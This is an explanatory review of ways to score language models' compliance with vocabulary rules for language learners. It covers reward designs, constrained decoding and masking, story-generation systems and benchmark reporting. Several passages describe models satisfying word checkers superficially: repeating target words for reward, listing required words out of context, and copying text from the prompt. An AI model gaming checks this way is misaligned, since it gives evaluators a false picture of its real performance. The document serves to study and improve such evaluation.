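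A count of violations is the simplest measure and the most useful to an editor, especially if the checker also lists the words, but it has to be adjusted for length. If 1% of a model's words are above the permitted level and the violations are independent, 22% of its 25-word replies and 80% of its 160-word stories will contain at least one violation. Two benchmarks with texts of different lengths can therefore produce very different failure rates for the same model.

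The level of the hardest word distinguishes "bureaucracy" from "asleep", which the other measures don't. But it ignores every other word in the text, so one wrong dictionary entry can change the result. If the list wrongly puts "house" at C1, every story containing that word is rated at least C1. The measure is also harsh on long texts, as Valentini and colleagues' results for published picture books showed. It works best as a warning reported alongside coverage.

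Any of these measures can use a different list, including the personal list of words that one learner knows, as in *SRS-Stories*.

### A reward for classroom dialogue

*Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate checker. The researchers trained models to practise spoken English with Chinese schoolchildren, and built word lists for four levels from mainstream textbooks. L1 is for the first four years of primary school, where pupils know only about 600 words, L2 is for the last two, and L3 and L4 are for junior and senior high school. The model plays a teacher who responds to the pupil, adds something and asks a question.

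During training, a program gives each reply a reward. It works as follows:

1. It skips names, numbers and fillers such as "um", and reduces every other word to its lemma.
2. It counts the remaining words and records a violation if any of them is above the target level or on no list.
3. It also counts T, the number of words exactly at the target level.
4. It gives a reward of 0 if the reply contains no question mark, more than two question marks, or text in another language.
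5. Otherwise, it checks the length. A reply should have 10 to 15 words at L1, 10 to 20 at L2, and 20 to 30 at L3 and L4.
6. If the length is wrong or there is a violation, the reward is 0.2.
7. If both are right, the reward is 0.8 at L1. At the other levels it is 0.5 + 0.15 × T, and the part that depends on T can't exceed 2.0.

This design avoids several weaknesses of the density score. Names and inflections now have little effect, and a single hard word removes most of the reward. Counting words at the target level also solves the problem of cumulative lists. At L3, a reply made up only of primary-school words gets 0.5, while one with four L3 words gets 1.1.

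A reply scores 0.2 whether it has one hard word, has ten, or is one word too long, so the score alone doesn't show what went wrong. Each repetition of a target-level word adds another 0.15, which rewards the model for repeating one. Yuan and colleagues also point out that fixed lists may treat valid derived words as unknown. If a list has "careless" but not "carelessly", then "carelessly" could count as a violation, though no teacher would object to it.

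The tests use a violation rate that also exempts words already used in the conversation. If a pupil mentions a dinosaur, the teacher can say "dinosaur" too. Each published rate corresponds almost exactly to a whole number of the test set's 427 dialogue turns, so the rate appears to be the share of turns with at least one violation.

Llama 3.1 8B broke the vocabulary rule in 55.3% of turns before training. Training with the vocabulary reward alone reduced this to 2.6%, or 11 turns, but the replies became much more alike. The complete method, which also rewards variety and general quality, reduced it to 6.8%. The program that tests the models is nearly the same as the one that rewards them, so these results show that the training worked, but not that pupils understood more.

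Yuan and colleagues also tested whether putting the complete list of permitted words in the prompt helps. Qwen2.5-7B had violations in 41.7% of turns without the list and 45.4% with it. This suggests that the smaller models might not have done much better on SpeciaLex if it had supplied its lists. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far better at using long lists.

### One short text, six measures

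The table shows the differences by scoring five versions of one text for A2 readers. All scores use the Oxford levels, with A2 in place of L2 for the reward. "Was" and "did" count as function words, and every function word is assumed to be on the list. The name "Tom" never counts as a violation or a content word, but it counts towards the total number of words except in the reward.

| Text | Density | Coverage | Out-of-vocabulary rate | Violations | Hardest word | Dialogue reward |
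|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom complained about the big cake. It was a disaster! Did you laugh? | 0.38 | 100% | 0% | 0 | A2 | 0.80 |
| Tom complained loudly about the big cake. It was a disaster! Did you laugh? | 0.36 | 83% | 7% | 1 | B1 | 0.20 |
| Tom complained ironically about the big cake. It was a disaster! Did you laugh? | 0.36 | 83% | 7% | 1 | C1 | 0.20 |
| Tom complained loudly. Big cold cake disaster! Did the girls laugh? | 0.64 | 88% | 9% | 1 | B1 | 0.20 |
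| Tom laughed at the big cake. It was cold! Did you laugh? | 0.42 | 100% | 0% | 0 | A1 | 0.50 |

The full-sentence version with "loudly" has 14 words, six of which are content words: "complained", "loudly", "big", "cake", "disaster" and "laugh". All but "loudly" are at A1 or A2, so the density is 5/14, the coverage 5/6 and the out-of-vocabulary rate 1/14. By the reward's count the sentence has 13 words, which is an acceptable length, but the violation lowers the reward to 0.2. Removing "loudly" raises the density by only 0.03 but raises the reward to 0.80, since "complained" and "disaster" are both exactly at A2 and add 0.15 each to the 0.5.

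The clipped version with "Big cold cake disaster!" has by far the highest density, but it breaks the rule. It scores better than the full sentence with "loudly" on coverage and worse on out-of-vocabulary rate. Both texts have one hard word, but the clipped version has more content words, which raises its coverage, and fewer words in all, which raises its out-of-vocabulary rate. Coverage is the right measure for a rule about content words, and both texts fall below the 95% threshold.

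The hardest word is the only measure that distinguishes the version with "loudly" from the one with "ironically". The version with "laughed at" uses no words above A1, so it has full coverage and no violations. Only the hardest word and the reward show that it contains no A2 vocabulary. This version should suit a teacher who wants a text that A2 readers can follow, but not one who wants them to practise A2 words.

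None of the six measures would tell a teacher that "Big cold cake disaster!" is barely English.

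## Obeying the list and writing well

"Big cold cake disaster!" is only one example of a text that obeys a rule about words and is still useless. Suppose a prompt asks a model to rewrite "Wet rungs are a slip hazard, so dry them before you climb" without the word "hazard". All of these replies comply:

| Reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| (no text) | It is empty. |
| Be careful! Be careful! Be careful! | It repeats itself. |
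| Rungs wet slip, so before climb dry. | It is ungrammatical. |
| Keep the floor dry so that nobody falls. | The model copied it from an example in the prompt. |
| Wet rungs are slippery. | It no longer tells the reader to dry the rungs. |
| You can slip on wet rungs, so dry them before you climb. | None |

All six replies get full marks for compliance, so a tester needs a second measurement. A minimum length would catch the empty reply, and a grammar check would catch the jumbled one. "Wet rungs are slippery" is harder to catch because it is a good sentence, and a tester has to compare it with the original to see that something is missing.

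### What models leave out when they obey

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) measured how much content models lose when they follow a trivial rule. They asked seven models 40 questions that call for long answers, with and without one of eight restrictions, such as a ban on commas, on the word "the", or on linking words like "however" and "therefore". The models obeyed most of the restrictions more than 90% of the time. But in side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o rated the restricted answers 17% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on which model wrote them.

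The ban on linking words most resembles a rule an editor might set. It lowered comprehensiveness by 16% for Mistral 7B, 22.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 36.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, although a full answer doesn't require words like "however". Ten people with scientific or technical training compared the same three models' answers under all eight restrictions, without knowing which answers were restricted. They found average losses of 17%, 27% and 47%.

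The measured drop in quality depends heavily on whether the judge compares answers directly. When GPT-4o mini scored Llama's answers one at a time, the restricted answers scored 3.5% lower than the unrestricted ones. When it compared the two side by side, the difference was 23.4%. A short answer without mistakes looks fine alone, but the comparison shows the judge how much more the model could have written.

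Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also had GPT-4o list the factual claims in some of the unrestricted answers and check which ones also appeared in the restricted versions. Only 49.8% did. This figure probably overstates the loss, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also contain different facts. Answers without bullet points, for example, kept 89% of the length but only 58% of the claims, so new facts had probably replaced some of the old ones. A fair test would also count how many claims two unrestricted answers share.

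The models' answers stayed closer to their normal length when the models wrote first and applied the rule afterwards. With a ban on commas or on "the", Llama's answers were 49% of their normal length, compared with 96% when it first answered without the ban and then rewrote the answer to follow it. For Mistral the figure rose from 52% to 91%, and for Qwen from 13% to 59%. This experiment used only ten questions and measured length, not quality. The models are also small or old by now, so current ones may lose less.

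### Forcing words in and keeping words out

Developers can also enforce a rule while the model writes. Constrained beam search makes required words appear, and word masking keeps unwanted words out.

Ordinary beam search keeps several unfinished texts at once, called the beam. At each step, a program extends every text with possible next pieces and keeps the few most probable results. A text that works in an unexpected word such as "gloves" would usually drop out. The constrained version protects such texts:

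1. The program extends every text in the beam, and also tries adding required words that are still missing.
2. It counts how many required words each result contains.
3. It sorts the results into groups by that count and reserves places in the beam for each group.
4. It fills each group's places with the most probable texts in that group.
5. It accepts a text as finished only when all the required words are present.

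Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, made this faster by dividing a fixed number of places among the groups, so the amount of work doesn't grow with the number of required words.

Suppose the beam has three places and the required words are "ladder" and "gloves". The program might keep "Before you climb, check" (neither word), "Before you climb the ladder" (one) and "Ladder gloves" (both). The last is a bad start to a notice, but the program keeps it because no other candidate contains both words, and it may build the finished text from it. This problem is worse in a story that has to contain ten unrelated words than in translation, where the original sentence usually has a natural place for each required word.

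Word masking uses the blocking method from the Taboo experiments, but blocks everything except the permitted words. At each step, a program blocks every piece of text that couldn't start or continue a permitted word. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining pieces so that they add up to 1, and the model chooses one of those pieces.

Suppose a story for A2 readers has reached "The trip was a", and the model gives "nightmare" a probability of 60%, "disaster" 6% and "game" 2%. If "disaster" and "game" are the only candidates the list permits, their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The model will then write "The trip was a game" a quarter of the time, although it originally gave that ending a 2% chance.

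Yuan and colleagues tested masking in their English-teaching dialogues and measured the variety and quality of the replies as well as violations. In the table, variety is higher when the replies are less alike, and quality is the average of four ratings out of 5 by GPT-5.1.

| Model and method | Violation rate | Variety | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 41.7% | 0.66 | 4.06 |
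| Qwen2.5-7B with masking | 9.4% | 0.65 | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, complete training method | 9.4% | 0.72 | 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 55.3% | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, vocabulary reward only | 2.6% | 0.39 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, complete training method | 6.8% | 0.72 | 4.34 |

Qwen had the same violation rate with masking as with the complete training method, but the quality of its text differed. For Llama, training on only the vocabulary reward gave the best compliance and the worst text, so choosing a version by violation rate alone would lead to the wrong choice.

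Yuan and colleagues write that masking severely harms quality, but the score fell by only 0.06. The ratings may have missed the main problem, because they cover relevance, following the task, richness and guiding the pupil, but not grammar. When the researchers used masked models to write training dialogues, they needed another model to correct the grammatical errors, wrong words and pointless repetition.

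### SRS-Stories: a model with a checker

*SRS-Stories* describes a system that combines a language model with flashcard software. The software chooses words for a learner to study, and the model writes a story that teaches them. If V is the set of words the learner knows and L is the set of new words, the rule has two parts:

- every word in the story belongs to V or L
- every word in L occurs at least three times.

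In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the learner knew every word up to a given level, and picked ten new words at random from the next level. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a story of 500 to 750 words. A program then reduced each word to its lemma and listed the ones the learner wouldn't know. The model had to replace those with simpler words while keeping the ten new ones. This process ran for up to five rounds.

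The researchers compared this with constrained beam search plus masking. They also tried two other ways of writing the first draft, starting with either a plan or an example sentence for each new word. The table shows averages over 200 English stories at B1 for each method. Qwen2.5 72B rated grammar and coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Unknown words | New words used at least once | Uses per new word | Grammar | Coherence |
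|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search and masking | 6.71% | 94.9% | 1.46 | 3.22 | 3.82 |
| Simple prompt, then rewriting | 0.64% | 95.4% | 1.92 | 4.05 | 4.22 |
| Example sentences, story, then rewriting | 0.46% | 95.3% | 1.42 | 4.08 | 4.11 |
| Plan, story, then rewriting | 0.52% | 96.4% | 2.68 | 3.98 | 4.17 |

Stories from beam search had about 36 unknown words each, while stories from the simple prompt with rewriting had about four. No method reached the required average of three uses per new word, though planning came close.

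The paper's main results list an unknown-word rate of 0.01% for planning, or about one unknown word in 16 stories, but the appendix lists 0.52% for the same stories. As a fraction, 0.52% is 0.0052, which rounds to 0.01, so someone probably forgot to convert the fraction to a percentage. Planning therefore avoided unknown words about as well as the other two drafting methods.

These figures measure Llama working with a checker, so they don't show how well Llama obeys a prompt on its own. The first prompt asks for a story that contains the ten new words but doesn't tell the model to avoid unknown words. The model is told which other words to avoid only when the program lists them. Beam search got no rounds of correction, so part of its disadvantage may come from having only one attempt. A teacher may not care how the system reaches 0.64%, but that figure isn't comparable to results from a benchmark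 that gives the model one prompt and one try.

### What readers thought of the stories

Twenty people rated stories in a language they had learned as a second language. They rated 50 English stories from beam search and 50 from the simple prompt with rewriting, as well as stories in Polish and Chinese. Judging by the numbers, each story received one rating.

| English stories | Grammar | Use of the new words | Coherence | Interest | Overall |
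|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 3.56 | 1.24 | 3.96 | 3.23 | 3.24 |
| Simple prompt, then rewriting | 4.08 | 3.88 | 3.92 | 2.94 | 3.08 |

Only the differences in grammar and word use are statistically significant. The score of 1.24 is surprising because beam search included nearly 95% of the new words in the main experiment. Some of its stories listed the words out of context, which satisfies a rule about required words but doesn't teach a learner anything.

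The ratings don't support the researchers' conclusion that their stories are also more coherent and interesting. They based it on the Qwen judge's scores. Qwen may favour its own writing, but this can't explain the difference between the methods, because Llama wrote all the stories in that comparison. The researchers warn that it could affect a separate comparison of models, in which Qwen's stories scored 4.76 for coherence and Llama's 4.27. In English, the judge's scores correlated moderately with people's (0.46 to 0.56). The judge was nearly useless in Polish, where the correlations were 0.21 for grammar, 0.07 for interest and −0.15 for coherence.

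Stories can also score well on quality while breaking a rule. In another version of the rewriting step, the program put the unknown words in bold instead of listing them. At C1, this version left only 36% of the new words in the stories, compared with 95% for the usual method. Yet the judge, Qwen, gave the two sets of stories almost the same scores for coherence (4.29 and 4.27) and interest (4.13 and 4.09). It wasn't told which words the stories were supposed to teach.

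One story printed in the paper, about a woman who restores an old carriage, shows how this can happen. Its ten target words include "reluctant", "imagine", "tuition" and "unexpectedly", but none of these four appears in the story. The sentence "Her friends and family were initially uncertain to support her idea" almost certainly had "reluctant to support" before a rewrite, which removed a word the learner was supposed to study and left a grammatical mistake.

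By a hand count, the ten words occur 35 times in that story, an average of 3.5 each. But "carriage" accounts for 25 of those uses, and only one other word ("timely") occurs three times. An average can therefore appear to meet the rule even when eight of the ten words break it.

### Does a word list change the grammar too?

In the Arabic experiment by Rabih and colleagues, adding required words to the prompt brought GPT-4o's essays closer to the target difficulty but further from the target linguistic profile. The researchers split that profile into four groups of features. A similarity of 1 is again a perfect match.

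| Features | Level only | Level and words | Sentence structure | Structure and words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and range of vocabulary | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grammatical relations | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Relations combined with parts of speech | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Adding the required words to a prompt that specified only the level affected more than vocabulary. The match for words per sentence improved from 0.72 to 0.89, but the match for verbs fell from 0.40 to 0.15.

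Part of the decline may come from essay length. Many of the features are simple counts, such as the number of nouns in an essay, and the match for total length also fell, from 0.79 to 0.67. But length can't explain all of the decline, because when the prompt included both words and sentence structure, total length matched well (0.93) while parts of speech matched far worse than with sentence structure alone.

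A close match doesn't necessarily mean good writing. Of the 3,428 reference essays, 3,220 were synthetic, so high similarity mostly shows that GPT-4o's essays resembled other machine-written ones. Rabih and colleagues don't report how many of the required words the essays contained. The experiment therefore shows what happened when the prompt asked for certain words, but not whether the essays that used the most of them were the ones with odd grammar.

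### Copying the answer from the prompt

Copying is a particular risk when a benchmark takes its rules from an existing text. *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) examined tests in which one model reads an article and lists instructions that the article satisfies, and another model has to follow them. This guarantees that the instructions are compatible, but it also leaks the article's content. One instruction, taken from a news report on student protests, was to identify the "Alaska Association of Student Government" as the organizer, which a model can do by repeating the name. Given enough instructions like this, a model can nearly rebuild the article by rearranging them and adding transitions.

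The remedy has three parts:

1. The builder takes two similar articles and keeps only instructions that both satisfy. The one about the organizer then becomes an instruction to describe the involvement of "student government or community groups", and the model has to decide which groups to write about.
2. A model writes an article from the topic alone, without seeing the instructions. The builder makes any instruction that this article happens to satisfy harder. For news, this applied to 53% of the instructions drawn from two articles and 23% of those drawn from one.
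3. After the test, another model summarizes each reply to a quarter of its length, and the judge checks the instructions again. An instruction that the model followed only in a passing detail will usually fail this check.

The second step relies on the same idea as an unconstrained baseline for a forbidden word. It was needed because instructions drawn from two articles tend to be vague. GPT-5 Mini followed 89.7% of the instructions drawn from single news articles and 95.1% of those drawn from pairs. After the easy instructions from pairs were made harder, it followed 78.2% of the instructions from pairs.

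The summary check is less convincing. In one run, GPT-5 Mini's full articles followed 80.8% of the instructions, and summaries of those articles followed 38.5%. But when the researchers asked it for an article as short as the summaries, it followed only 41.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from lack of space, not from superficial obedience. For Llama 3 8B, the summaries followed 6.9% and the short articles 21.3%, so in that case the check does seem to reveal something about the writing.

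Sharma and colleagues tested instructions about content. The summary check wouldn't suit most rules about words, because a good summary can leave out a required word. But a model can also pass a word checker by copying. In SpeciaLex, the prompts for open generation include finished stories that supposedly obey the rule. A model could return one of them with a few nouns changed, and the density script would score it like any other story. A simple precaution is to flag replies that share long runs of words with the prompt. General scores for similarity of meaning would work poorly here, since Sharma and colleagues found that such scores barely separated a model that copied a lot from one that copied less.

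### What a paired report should contain

*Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (Nishida and Ishiguro, 2026) is close to an exemplary report. The researchers trained small models to describe a photograph in one sentence with basic or advanced vocabulary, simple or complex syntax, and a set number of words. They finalized the models, prompts and scoring before generating descriptions for the last 100 photographs. Their 4-billion-parameter model met all the requests in 24.5% of those descriptions before training and 48.8% after.

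The scores for each request show where such gains came from. On an earlier set of photographs, scored with a more lenient length rule, success rose from 74.4% to 96.6% for syntax but only from 60.1% to 64.8% for vocabulary. The combined score alone could have suggested that the model had learned to control its vocabulary.

The training used the same automatic rules as the test, so Nishida and Ishiguro also had 16 people rate descriptions without knowing which version of the model had written them. Faithfulness to the photograph averaged 4.54 out of 5 before training and 4.65 after, and naturalness stayed at 4.74. But about three quarters of all ratings were 5, so the study could have missed a small loss of quality.

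They also found a case in which improving compliance reduced the content covered. Their largest model often wrote too much when the task allowed several sentences. A program that stopped it at the first suitable sentence ending raised success on all three requests from 10.5% to 37.3%. However, in an automated check of some of these descriptions, the share of important facts covered fell by 4.8 percentage points.

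A report on word rules should therefore include:

- **Compliance with each rule and with all of them together**, beside the same figures for texts written without the rules.
- **The share of texts that both comply and are good enough.** Two separate averages can't provide this. If 80% of the texts comply and 80% are well written, the share that does both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.
- **A side-by-side comparison** with a text the same model wrote without the rule or, for rewriting, with the original. The judge should check whether facts and instructions survived, and the report should say how often the judge agreed with people.
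- **Separate ratings for grammar, content and the use of required words**, since beam search put the words into its stories but used them badly.
- **Length, repetition and overlap with the prompt**, all of which a program can measure.
- **The number of attempts and the help the model got**, with results for the first draft as well as the final one. For *SRS-Stories*, this would show how much of the 0.64% is due to Llama and how much to the checker.
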